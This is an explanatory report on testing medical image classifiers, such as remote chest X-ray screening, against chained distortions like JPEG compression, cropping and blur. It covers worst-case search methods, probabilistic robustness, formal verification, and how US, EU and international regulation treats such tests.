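Strengths taken from a service's own log are the most relevant to its patients. The remote chest X-ray service in the previous section could read the JPEG quality of each incoming picture from the step sizes in its file. The table uses invented data to show how to turn such a log into the five strengths the test plan needs.

| Strength | JPEG quality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
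| 1 | 80 | Half of the logged images have this quality or lower |
| 2 | 65 | One in five |
| 3 | 50 | One in 20 |
| 4 | 35 | One in 100 |
| 5 | 25 | The lowest quality at which readers still find the disease |

Strength 1 is the typical strength for the tests that switch each distortion on or off. The log doesn't record tilt, but the service could estimate it from the corners of the film in a sample of photographs.

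A log also shows which extremes occur together, which testers can easily misjudge. Suppose the service records how much the app shrinks each image, how strongly the app compresses it, and how strongly the upload software compresses it again. For each setting, the tester picks a limit that only 5% of images exceed. If the settings are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of images, or one in 8,000, exceed all three limits. If poor bandwidth causes all three extremes, nearly one image in 20 does. In a service with 100,000 images a year, about 12 images would exceed all three limits in the first case and almost 5,000 in the second.

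Most services will fall between these two cases. If 4% of images come over a poor connection, and each setting has a 90% chance of being extreme for those images, all three are extreme in about 0.04 × 0.9³ of all images, or one in 34. Extreme values are scattered among the images sent over good connections and almost never coincide there.

Counting the images in which all three are extreme is more reliable than multiplying percentages, but it takes a large log. The service needs about 24,000 images to have a 95% chance of logging a combination that occurs once in 8,000. When the tester draws random chains, it is best to copy all the settings from one logged image instead of drawing each setting separately, so that the simulated images have the same mixture of good and bad connections as the real ones.

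A setting that appears in a log isn't necessarily safe, since a messaging app may well compress some radiographs until the disease is no longer visible. The log also covers only the clinics and phones the service has now.

### The limit for expert readers

If a distortion hides the disease from a competent reader, the image's original label no longer holds, and a classifier's mistake on that image is not a fair test result. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), a study of general rather than medical machine vision, turns this idea into a procedure. Researchers show participants increasingly distorted images and estimate the range of distortion in which people's performance does not suffer. The software's correct answers must stay correct throughout that range.

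For a diagnostic classifier, the readers have to be specialists, and the limit depends on what they are looking for. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020) describes tests of neural networks on breast images with the fine detail filtered out. Filtering made the networks less confident about every type of lesion. The researchers then trained new networks on filtered images to check whether confidence had dropped because the images were unfamiliar or because they had lost information. This largely helped with soft tissue lesions. It helped only slightly with microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, and the loss remained clear under the strongest filters because they had removed the evidence in the fine detail. A blur limit that readers set for soft tissue lesions would therefore allow too much blur for microcalcifications.

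To find a limit, a tester can ask several radiologists to read images at each strength, in random order and without the originals. The limit is the strongest setting at which their sensitivity stays within a margin the tester set beforehand. A narrow margin needs a large study. If a radiologist finds the disease in 45 of 50 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% ± 8 percentage points. The radiologists must also read images that have gone through the whole chain, not only each step. Official guidance on compression, covered in the next section, doesn't replace this check.

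The readers' limit sets how far to test the classifier, and the log shows whether the service receives pictures beyond that limit. Suppose readers can no longer see the disease below quality 40, but some pictures in the log arrived at quality 35. The tester should stop the classifier's test at 40. The service should ask the clinics that sent the poorer pictures to send them again as files, since no classifier can solve that problem.

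### One worst chain, or one for each image

Once the strengths have limits, a tester can ask how badly the classifier might do within them. There are two ways to define the worst case, and they can give very different answers. Suppose three chains each make a classifier misread a different five of 100 images:

| Images | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C | At least one chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
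| 6–10 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 11–15 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 16–100 | right | right | right | right |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The fixed worst chain is the single chain that causes the most errors when applied to every image. To find it, the tester averages the errors over all images for each chain and takes the highest average. Here all three chains tie, with an error rate of 5%. The per-image worst case uses the most harmful chain for each image and then averages the results, which gives an error rate of 15%. This rate can never be lower than the rate for the fixed worst chain.

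The fixed worst chain suits a hospital or service where most images follow one route, because it measures how badly the classifier would do if that route were the worst one. The service can then change or forbid the route. The per-image worst case matters more to a patient, because it shows that for 15 people in 100, the diagnosis can depend on which phone or app the doctor used, even though every route looks equally safe on average.

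The per-image worst-case error rate grows with the number of chains tested. If each of 48 chains had an independent 1% chance of causing an error on each image, at least one would cause an error on 38% of images. Real chains tend to fail on the same low-margin images, so the increase is usually smaller. The tester should still state how many chains the figure covers.

### Searching for the worst chain

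The simplest search is a grid. The tester fixes a few strengths for each distortion, runs every combination, and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. This finds the worst combination on the grid, but it can miss a worse one between the chosen strengths. The strongest setting doesn't always cause the most errors of a given kind. The scaphoid classifier missed more fractures under moderate JPEG compression than under the strongest, so a grid with only the two ends of the range would not have found its lowest sensitivity.

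Random search replaces the grid with k random chains:

1. Draw a chain at random from those allowed.
2. Apply it to every test image and measure accuracy.
3. Keep the chain if its accuracy is the lowest so far.
4. Repeat until k chains have been tried.

The number of random draws needed depends on how rare the bad chains are. If 1% of all chains are bad enough to matter, 299 draws give a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If only 0.1% are, the same chance takes 2,995 draws. These figures don't depend on the total number of possible chains, so random search remains practical even when there are too many chains for a grid search.

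An evolutionary search uses the chains it has already tried to propose better ones. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, proceeded as follows:

1. Draw ten chains at random and measure the classifier's accuracy after each.
2. Pick parents from the ten at random, favouring chains with low accuracy.
3. Cut each pair of parents at the same random point and swap the ends. For example, blur–resize–compress and glare–crop–recompress might become blur–crop–recompress and glare–resize–compress.
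4. Replace each step of the new chains with a random one, with a probability of 10%.
5. Measure the new chains, remember the worst so far, and return to step 2.

They compared this with random search on classifiers of handwritten digits and of small photographs (CIFAR-10), and on a face detector. The table gives accuracy under the worst chain found and, in brackets, approximately how many chains were tried.

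| Task | No distortion | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three steps | 99.3% | 16.0% (10,000) | 12.2% (6,000) |
| CIFAR-10, five steps | 94.6% | 72.4% (1,000) | 56.5% (3,000) |
| Faces, three steps | 87.8% | 78.9% (15,000) | 70.5% (6,000) |
| Faces, five steps | 87.8% | 51.6% (15,000) | 17.4% (6,000) |

The comparison on CIFAR-10 is unfair to random search, which tried only a third as many chains as the evolutionary search. On faces, the evolutionary search found much more damaging chains with fewer trials, so its advantage there is real. However, its results varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three runs on CIFAR-10.

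Volpi and Murino did not check that their chains preserved the labels. They relied on short chains of mostly colour and contrast changes, and noticed that the face detector tended to fail when features such as the nose were hard to see. A search for low accuracy will move towards chains that destroy the evidence for the label if the limits allow it. A medical tester should therefore set the limits from reader studies before the search, and have a radiologist read images from the worst chain afterwards. The search should also keep physical steps in their true order, for instance by varying only their strengths and which ones are applied.

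They also used the search for training, adding each harmful chain to the training images and then searching again. Under a fresh evolutionary search, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 91.3% for networks trained this way and 86.2% for networks trained on random chains. Random chains, which are much simpler to produce, thus gave most of the improvement over 56.5%.

### Searching with gradients

Random and evolutionary searches need only the classifier's outputs, so a hospital can run them on a commercial product. A developer with access to the network itself can use its gradients, which show how a small change in a setting would alter the loss, a number that is high when the network is confidently wrong. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes a gradient-based search for combinations of changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

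For each image, the search starts every setting at a random value within its allowed range. It then moves each setting a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it leaves the range. The search repeats this ten times to get a strength fitted to that image.

The order of the changes has no in-between values, so it can't be optimized directly with gradients. Hsiung and colleagues solved this with a table of weights that has a row for each position in the chain and a column for each kind of change. At each position, the software blends the effects of all the changes according to their weights. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss, then gives each change the single position that best fits the weights.

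On everyday photographs, a standard network was 76.1% accurate on unchanged images, 31.2% accurate after the five changes were applied in random order, and 20.6% accurate after they were applied in the learned order. The search fitted the strengths to each image in both cases, so the gap of more than ten points comes from the order. Accuracy also fell when more changes were applied in sequence, from 50.9% for hue alone to 21.1% for all five in another set of runs.

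Because each image receives its own settings, these figures estimate the per-image worst case and aren't directly comparable with the fixed worst chains of Volpi and Murino. The method would also need changes for telehealth, because rounding in JPEG compression has no useful gradient. With a step size of 20, coefficients of 33.0 and 33.1 both become 40, so a small change usually has no effect but occasionally shifts the result by a full step. A developer would have to use a smooth approximation of the rounding during the search, then confirm the result with the real JPEG software.

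### Measuring the worst chain again

A search picks the chain with the lowest accuracy on the images tested, and that accuracy is partly due to chance. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 chains on 200 images, and the classifier's true accuracy is 90% after every chain. If the results were independent, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 83%. In practice, all the chains are tested on the same images, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

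The remedy is to search for the worst chain on one set of patients and then measure it once on another. Volpi and Murino searched and measured on the same images. This matters little for their CIFAR-10 results, because the test set has 10,000 images and the losses were 20 points or more, but it can matter more in medicine, where test sets often contain only a few hundred images.

The worst chain can differ from image to image, so the tester has to repeat the whole search on the new images to find the per-image worst case. If the chains include random noise or glare, the tester also has to run each image's chosen chain several times with new random draws. Otherwise an error may come from one unlucky draw rather than from the chain's settings.

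Even a careful search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, using a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. An earlier search, over the same five kinds of change that Hsiung and colleagues used, made the network fail on 35.5% of images. Sun and colleagues kept the same overall limits but allowed longer chains in which a change could occur more than once, and the failure rate rose to 49.1%. For example, if the limit on total rotation was 10 degrees and a chain had two rotations, each could be up to 5 degrees.

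### How often plausible distortions cause failure

A worst-case result doesn't show how often that case occurs. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case measures may be less representative of medical practice, and that some risk will always remain and needs managing. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly after a random distortion drawn from a stated distribution. A tester can estimate it for a chain of degradations by applying, say, 100 plausible versions of the chain to an image and calculating the fraction classified correctly. The average of these fractions over all images estimates the expected accuracy.

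Zhang and colleagues also describe the measure as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, but their formula counts correct answers. The two differ when the classifier gives an image the same wrong label every time, because the prediction is unchanged but never correct. Counting correct answers is more useful for a clinic.

The smaller of two networks tested on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, was ResNet-18, which classified about 90.7% of clean images correctly. With one kind of distortion applied at a time, its accuracy fell to 77.0% when colour saturation varied, 66.0% when images were out of focus and 40.2% under motion blur. The larger network did better on out-of-focus images, at 72.3%, but no better under motion blur.

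These figures assume that every image has the distortion being tested. If 5% of images had motion blur and the rest were clean, the smaller network would be right 88.2% of the time. The researchers took their kinds of distortion from general computer vision and chose the settings in advance, so the results don't yet show how often a classifier would fail in a laboratory. The measure needs the log described above, including which settings occur together, and its result can be no more reliable than that log.

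An average can also hide a high error rate for one group of patients. Suppose classifier A makes errors on 2% of images from most clinics but 30% from one clinic that uses an old phone and supplies 1% of all images. Classifier B makes errors on 3% of images from every clinic. A is better on probabilistic robustness, with an expected error rate of 2.3% against 3% for B. B is better under the fixed worst chain, with an error rate of 3% against 30% for A. A service that can replace the phone should do so and choose A. If it can't, the choice depends on whether it is willing to accept a 30% error rate for that clinic's patients, and it needs both the average and worst-case figures to decide.

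### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification tries to prove that no distortion within a stated range can change the classifier's answer for a given image. One method calculates limits on the classifier's output over the whole range instead of testing single settings. Suppose brightness may change by up to 10 grey levels either way, and the software calculates that the margin stays above −0.1 throughout. This result is inconclusive because the limits are rough and the true margin may never be negative. The software then splits the range into darker and brighter halves and calculates again. If the margin stays above 0.2 in both halves, this proves that the answer can't change within the range.

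DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, tried this on small networks for pneumonia and skin lesions, using 28 × 28 pixel images. They compared a uniform brightness change with noise that could alter each pixel separately. They ran two verification programs on 20 correctly classified images per setting and report that the 640 runs produced 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided results. Their comparison of the two programs adds up to slightly different totals (406, 160 and 74), but the programs never contradicted each other.

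On chest X-rays, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam allowed brightness changes of 5 or 10 grey levels but pixel noise of only 1 or 3. Results from such unequal limits don't support their conclusion that brightness changes expose more severe failures than noise. At equal limits, worst-case noise would be at least as harmful as the worst-case brightness change, because noise can also change every pixel by the same amount.

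A proof covers every setting in the range, but only for one image. Even if verification succeeds on all 20 images, it might succeed on as few as 86% of similar images. The test also left out cropping, resizing and compression, and it used networks far smaller than those in current use.

For many distortions, a tester can get the same certainty without special software by trying every setting. JPEG has about 100 quality settings in common software, and an app can resize only to whole numbers of pixels. Trying 100 qualities at each of 400 widths takes 40,000 runs, or about seven minutes per image at 100 runs a second, and finds the worst case for that image and that chain. Formal verification is worth its difficulty when there are too many possibilities to try. For example, noise that changes each pixel by at most one grey level gives a 784-pixel image 3⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, more than any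 computer could run.

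## What single-distortion tests can support in regulation

A company usually has to convince a regulator that a diagnostic classifier is safe and works before selling it. Its evidence of robustness may come entirely from single-distortion tests, even though the classifier will receive images that have undergone several distortions in sequence. The regulator then has to decide how much weight to give the test results, and current law offers little guidance on this.

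### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic software in the United States. Its main document on such software, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends what manufacturers should put in an application and how they should manage risk over a product's lifetime. The document is still a draft, marked "not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Because FDA guidance contains recommendations, even the final version would not oblige anyone to test distortions, singly or together.

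Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers can get advance approval for changes they expect to make to a model, such as retraining it on new images. The FDA asks them to assess the collective effect of all the planned changes as well as the effect of each one. The same reasoning would justify combined distortion tests, but the plans cover only the manufacturer's own changes to its product, not outside changes such as an update to a messaging app.

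For mammography, the FDA has avoided deciding how much compression is safe. In the preamble to its mammography rule, the FDA (2023) rejected requests to allow lossy compression, partly because there was no consensus on how much loss is acceptable. Facilities must keep the original mammogram and provide it on request, and an image that has lost data generally doesn't count as the original. The American College of Radiology (ACR) tells facilities that they must use lossless images for final interpretation and storage.

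The rule also requires that a doctor interpreting a mammogram taken on film receive the original film rather than a scan, although a scan may be used for comparison with a newer examination. This avoids several distortions without anyone having to test them. But the rule applies only to mammography, so it doesn't cover a chest X-ray sent by phone.

### Rules in the European Union

Two EU laws apply to diagnostic classifiers. The newer one, the AI Act, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and the law firm Taylor Wessing describes AI-enabled medical devices as confirmed high-risk. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those due to interaction with people or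 other systems.

A doctor's crop followed by an app's compression fits that description fairly well, but Article 15 names no distortions, single or combined, and no test method. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. It does name adversarial examples, under cybersecurity, so it covers attacks on a classifier more specifically than everyday image damage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Nolte et al. found shortcomings in these provisions and wanted their analysis to inform future standards and benchmarks.

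Manufacturers must also declare the product's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't specify which images to measure it on, so a manufacturer could declare accuracy on clean images for a product that mostly receives phone photographs.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for AI in products under EU safety legislation is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Cobalt, another law firm, lists medical devices among those products. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product legislation already protects people equally well. Taylor Wessing reports that in December 2025 the Commission had proposed going further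 for medical devices by making the device rules the primary framework.

Those device rules, in Regulation (EU) 2017/745, already apply. If a device is meant for use with other devices or equipment, the whole combination, including the connection between them, must be safe, and the manufacturer must state any restrictions on the combination. Software for mobile devices must account for outside conditions such as light level. Manufacturers must also set minimum requirements for hardware and networks. These rules come closer to covering a chain of distortions than Article 15 does, because a regulator could treat a phone, its camera software and a classifier as a combination. But the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to test distortions together, and it is debatable whether a general messaging app counts as equipment.

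### International standards and guidance

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, the kind of proof described in the previous section. These methods can handle one or several distortions if the tester can describe the range of changes mathematically. The series applies to neural networks in general, so users have to decide which distortions and strengths are relevant to their medical application.

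In 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) published regulatory considerations on AI for health, covering documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and cooperation between the parties involved. WHO recommends validating a system on data that represent its intended population and setting. From 2018 to 2023, it also ran a joint group with the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, to develop ways of benchmarking health AI. This work can help a regulator judge whether test images came from the right patients, but it is too general to help decide whether those images should also have been photographed, cropped and compressed.

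No binding rule described here explicitly requires testing a chain of distortions, so a manufacturer could comply with a good deal of law and guidance without testing two distortions together.

### Compression limits for human readers

Radiology societies have set numerical limits for one distortion, lossy compression. In 2008 Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advised a compression ratio of about 10 for chest radiographs, while the Canadian Association of Radiologists accepted 20 to 30. Both accepted lossy compression of mammograms, although the FDA generally does not accept it for original mammograms. The societies based their limits on whether radiologists could still read the images.

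A classifier may need a stricter compression limit than radiologists do. At an average JPEG ratio of 28, within the Canadian range, the chest X-ray classifier in the study by Hung and colleagues produced many false positives for COVID-19. The comparison is rough because archives usually store radiographs with 16 bits per pixel and ordinary pictures have 8, so the same ratio leaves an ordinary picture with half as many bits per pixel. Still, a manufacturer can't cite a limit for radiologists as evidence about its software.

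These limits also don't transfer well to chains. A compression ratio compares the final file with the uncompressed image, so it doesn't show how many times software has saved the image. A radiograph saved once at a ratio of 10 and one saved three times, with a crop between the saves, can have similar file sizes but different damage. A DICOM header can record a lossy compression ratio for each compression, but exporting the image to an ordinary picture format removes the header.

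### What a pass and a failure show

The case against relying on single-distortion tests for approval has four steps:

1. Classifiers in use receive images that have been through chains.
2. The results of single-distortion tests don't determine the result for a chain.
3. So passing the single tests doesn't show that a classifier is safe on the images it will receive.
4. Failing a single test does show a problem, if the strength is within the product's intended use.

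Single-distortion tests can be enough for a product whose images go through at most one distortion outside its own software. A classifier that reads DICOM files straight from one manufacturer's X-ray machine may have no such distortion. Its own cropping and resizing are part of the product, so any test of the whole product includes them. If the hospital adds one compression step, testing that step on the hospital's own images covers the whole chain. Single-distortion tests aren't enough for a telehealth product, because a phone photograph has been through several steps before it leaves the phone.

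Suppose a classifier labels 95% of images correctly when either of two distortions is applied alone. If applying both causes errors only on images that the classifier already mislabels under at least one distortion alone, accuracy after both is at least 90%. But single-distortion tests can't show whether this condition holds. If each distortion reduces the classifier's margin on many images without causing an error, the two together can reduce accuracy almost to zero.

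Passing a single-distortion test is still evidence that a classifier is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often unsafe classifiers also pass. The table gives invented results for 200 classifiers, half of which are safe on images with chained distortions.

| | Pass the single tests | Fail at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 safe on chains | 95 | 5 |
| 100 unsafe on chains | 60 | 40 |

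Before the tests, a regulator would give each of these classifiers a 50% chance of being safe. A pass raises that chance to 61% (95 of the 155 that pass are safe), and a failure lowers it to 11% (5 of the 45 that fail). A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because few safe classifiers fail but many unsafe ones pass.

Harder tests can make a pass more informative. If the regulator raised the distortion strengths until only 20 of the unsafe classifiers passed, along with 80 of the safe ones, a classifier that passed would have an 80% chance of being safe. However, 20 safe classifiers would now fail. Nobody seems to have measured these proportions for medical classifiers. Doing so would require running many products through both kinds of test.

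A little evidence from outside medicine suggests that single distortions are informative. In the RealDeg-Bench results, the three detectors compared earlier ranked in the same order by accuracy after one step as after five, but in a different order on clean images. Three detectors are too few to establish a pattern, and a correct ranking doesn't show how accurate each detector will be after five steps.

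A manufacturer can also strengthen its case by reporting the classifier's scores as well as pass or fail results. If the margin for nearly every image is several times larger than the sum of the score changes from each distortion alone, mild distortions applied in sequence are less likely to cause an error. The regulator would still need a few tests with distortions applied in sequence to check that the score changes roughly add up.

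A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but the tester still has to apply the distortion at the stage of image handling where it occurs in practice. Lin and colleagues, for example, compressed only the final crop of the wrist, so a failure in their test doesn't prove that the classifier would fail at a hospital that compresses whole radiographs.

A failure can also be due to chance. Suppose a regulator requires 88% sensitivity, and a classifier reaches 85% on 200 ill patients. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 88% would score 85% or lower roughly one time in eight. Running many single-distortion tests makes false alarms more likely, so the regulator should ask for a repeat on new patients before acting on a narrow failure.

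A product can still reach the market after a confirmed failure. If the classifier fails at JPEG quality 30 but works well at 60, the manufacturer can exclude low-quality images from the product's intended use or train the classifier on them.

### Clinical studies on real images

A manufacturer might object that combined tests are unnecessary if its clinical study uses images from real clinics, because those images already contain combined degradations, in the order and at the strengths that occur in practice.

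For common ways of capturing images, a study of images captured the same way is better evidence than any simulation. A screening programme that photographs its films the way Ridhi and colleagues did in Bihar learns more from their results than from separate tests of blur, glare and tilt.

The objection is weaker for rare routes. Suppose a study has 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and 2% of images go through an especially harmful chain of degradations. Only about two of the ill patients will have such an image. If the classifier misses both, overall sensitivity falls by about two percentage points, which a study of that size can't distinguish from chance. A simulation can put all 100 ill patients' images through the same chain.

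Some clinical studies don't include chains of degradations. For example, a manufacturer can test its classifier on hospital archive files that no one has photographed or forwarded. Good results from several hospitals don't fix this, since all the archives may hold the same type of clean file. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined over 50 large biomedical models and found that the most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across datasets. They point out that this guarantees little, because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. About 32% of the models had no robustness assessment, and another 32% had very limited ones.

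A regulator who receives a clinical study should ask how the images reached the classifier. Shadow deployment is one design that includes the route images take in practice. The software runs on incoming images, but doctors don't act on its results. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the forms of evidence the FDA is considering for generative AI devices. It would suit an ordinary classifier equally well.

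### The cost of testing combinations

A regulator doesn't need combined tests of every possible chain of distortions, which limits the expense manufacturers can object to. In the test plan for a remote chest X-ray service, the main expense was the radiologist's time. Reading 500 distorted pneumonia images mixed with 500 healthy ones, at two minutes each, takes about 33 hours.

Manufacturers could share much of this cost, because whether a radiologist can still see pneumonia after a given chain of degradations doesn't depend on the classifier. A public body could run one reader study for each disease and type of image, publish the degradation limits, and let every manufacturer test within them. Testing a new version of a classifier would then require only computation.

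The FDA faces a harder problem with generative AI, which can accept almost any question and answer it in many ways. In August, the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper about such products (FDA, 2026). According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), it doubts whether exhaustive testing is practical for them and is considering an approach based on how clinicians earn their credentials. That doubt applies much less to a classifier with one type of input, two possible answers and a few dozen realistic chains of degradations.

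### Useful products that would fail

A more serious objection is that testing with harsh simulated chains of degradations could lead regulators to reject products that would help patients. Suppose a classifier would screen 10,000 people, 500 of whom have pneumonia. It detects 90% of cases on ordinary images but only 50% after a harsh chain that affects 1% of images, so it would find about 448 cases. If the clinics would find only 300 without it, rejecting the product because of the two extra misses would leave almost 150 more cases undiagnosed.

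This is a good reason not to reject a product automatically because of its worst simulated result. The test is still worth running, since the regulator can't make this calculation without knowing how much harm the chain causes and how common it is. The regulator could also approve the product and have the software refuse images that show signs of the harsh chain. The five affected patients with pneumonia would then need another photograph or another test.

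The calculation changes if all the affected images come from one clinic, because half of its pneumonia patients would then get a false reassurance.

Most of this objection disappears if the test stays within the limits set by expert readers and real use.

### Who controls the pipeline

Manufacturers can also argue that they don't control what happens to an image before it reaches the classifier. Hospitals choose their archives and export settings, and doctors choose their phones. On this view, a hospital that feeds poor images to a good classifier is responsible for the results.

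The mammography rule supports part of this argument. A commenter asked the FDA to warn facilities about compatibility problems in the imaging and reading chain. The agency agreed that facilities are responsible for using compatible equipment but saw no need for a warning, reasoning that facilities would readily notice whether their equipment worked together. A mammography unit that can't send files to the archive fails visibly, but a classifier usually doesn't, because it returns scores for badly compressed images as well as good ones.

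A hospital can control its pipeline only if it knows which settings matter, and it rarely has the diagnosed images, staff or access needed to find out. The manufacturer is better placed to run the tests, and the hospital to keep to the resulting limits. In telehealth, neither controls the messaging app that compresses the images, so dividing responsibility between them leaves out the company that makes the app.

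Under EU law, manufacturers can't disregard the pipeline either. Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for the system's design, including resilience to faults that arise through other systems, and the Medical Device Regulation covers combinations of equipment.

### Fitting the tests to a specification

Xian and colleagues propose keeping robustness tests feasible and relevant by writing a robustness specification for each task, a list of the situations in which the product must keep working. Each entry links a cause of degradation to the performance measure that needs protecting, and testers turn it into a few quantitative tests.

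They contrast this with tests built around a simplified threat. For a brain MRI model, such a test might allow any change to the pixels up to a fixed mathematical distance, without checking that the altered image resembles real scanner output. Their approach would test common imaging artefacts instead. The two tests can overlap, since a realistic artefact may also fall within the distance limit.

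Xian and colleagues want regulators to require robustness specifications, because they find that existing rules include robustness but lack detail on how to test it. Their example specification, for software that drafts MRI reports, covers images from the ten largest scanner makers, differences in contrast, cropping and resolution, and common artefacts. It allows the software to refuse images whose quality is too low.

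The proposal concerns large, general-purpose biomedical models, but it fits classifiers well, perhaps even better, because a classifier has fewer uses to list. Xian and colleagues note that several causes of degradation can act at once, but their examples don't state which ones occur together. A manufacturer could therefore test each entry separately, which would amount to single-distortion testing. To prevent this, the specification should also list chains of degradations. The table shows what such a specification might contain for the remote chest X-ray service, with invented values.

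| Part of the specification | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Phone photograph of a chest film on a light box |
| Permitted steps, in order | Tilt up to 15°, phone's JPEG save, optional crop, app's resize and JPEG save |
| Limits on arrival | At least 1,000 pixels wide, JPEG quality 40 or higher |
| Performance | Sensitivity of at least 85% and specificity of at least 80% after every permitted chain |
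| Refusals | No more than 10% of images, reported separately for ill and healthy patients |

Such a specification settles much of the argument about extreme distortions, because a poor result at JPEG quality 20 can't count against a product that refuses such images. It also gives hospitals settings they can check. The limit on refusals is necessary because a manufacturer could otherwise pass by refusing every difficult image.

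Manufacturers could still write specifications to suit their products. A manufacturer could list only perfect photographs, pass easily, and sell the classifier to clinics that can't take them. Xian and colleagues want specifications to be endorsed by the research community and to take account of who will use the product. A regulator could also ask for a sample of images from the intended clinics and check how many fall within the specification. If only 60% do, the product isn't suitable for those clinics, even if it performs well on that 60%.

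The proposal is a commentary and offers no evidence that products tested this way fail less often. Its main strength is that it makes the manufacturer state which images the robustness claim covers.

### Comparing the regulatory options

A regulator can address different parts of the problem by requiring combined tests before approval, restricting the images a product may receive, or relying on monitoring after release.

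| Option | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined tests before approval | Harmful interactions in known chains | Unknown chains and later changes | Reader studies and diagnosed images |
| Restricted inputs | Images outside the tested range | Damage that leaves no trace in the file | Refused images and excluded clinics |
| Monitoring after release | Real chains, including new ones | Rare failures and missed diagnoses that never come to light | Harm before detection |

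Restricting inputs takes the least effort and makes the other options easier. If doctors in the remote chest X-ray service had to send photographs as files, the app would no longer resize them and save them a second time. This would cut the number of on/off chains in the test plan from 48 to 16. The mammography rule restricts inputs in a similar way for a whole field.

A restriction in the instructions does little if busy doctors don't read it. Software can enforce part of it by checking each file's width and JPEG step sizes and rejecting images outside the limits. But the software can't reliably detect whether an image was compressed earlier, and a rejection can mean an extra trip for the patient, as in the Thai eye clinics. Strict limits could exclude the clinics with the worst phones and connections, which may also have the fewest radiologists.

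Combined tests are the only option that can reveal a harmful interaction between distortions before it affects a patient. They deserve most weight when images normally pass through several steps outside the manufacturer's control, and least when the product accepts only lossless files from specified machines. They can't cover app versions released after testing.

Monitoring can catch such changes, but waiting for missed diagnoses is slow. Suppose an app update lowers a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 75%, and the service raises an alarm if the classifier misses seven or more of 33 patients with confirmed pneumonia. This rule would detect the drop about 75% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time if sensitivity had not changed. At five confirmed cases a month, collecting 33 would take almost seven months. In that time, the update would cause about five extra misses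 among the confirmed cases, and more among patients whose pneumonia was never confirmed.

In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmarking and reviews of samples by clinicians. For image classifiers, that trade would be hard to justify for chains of degradations that a manufacturer could quickly simulate. It makes more sense for changes that no one could have tested in advance.

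Monitoring finds problems much faster if the service checks the images as well as the diagnoses. For example, if an app update changes the compression, the service can detect the change in the step sizes of incoming files within a day or so. It can then pause automatic results for the affected images while the manufacturer reruns the combined tests with the new settings.
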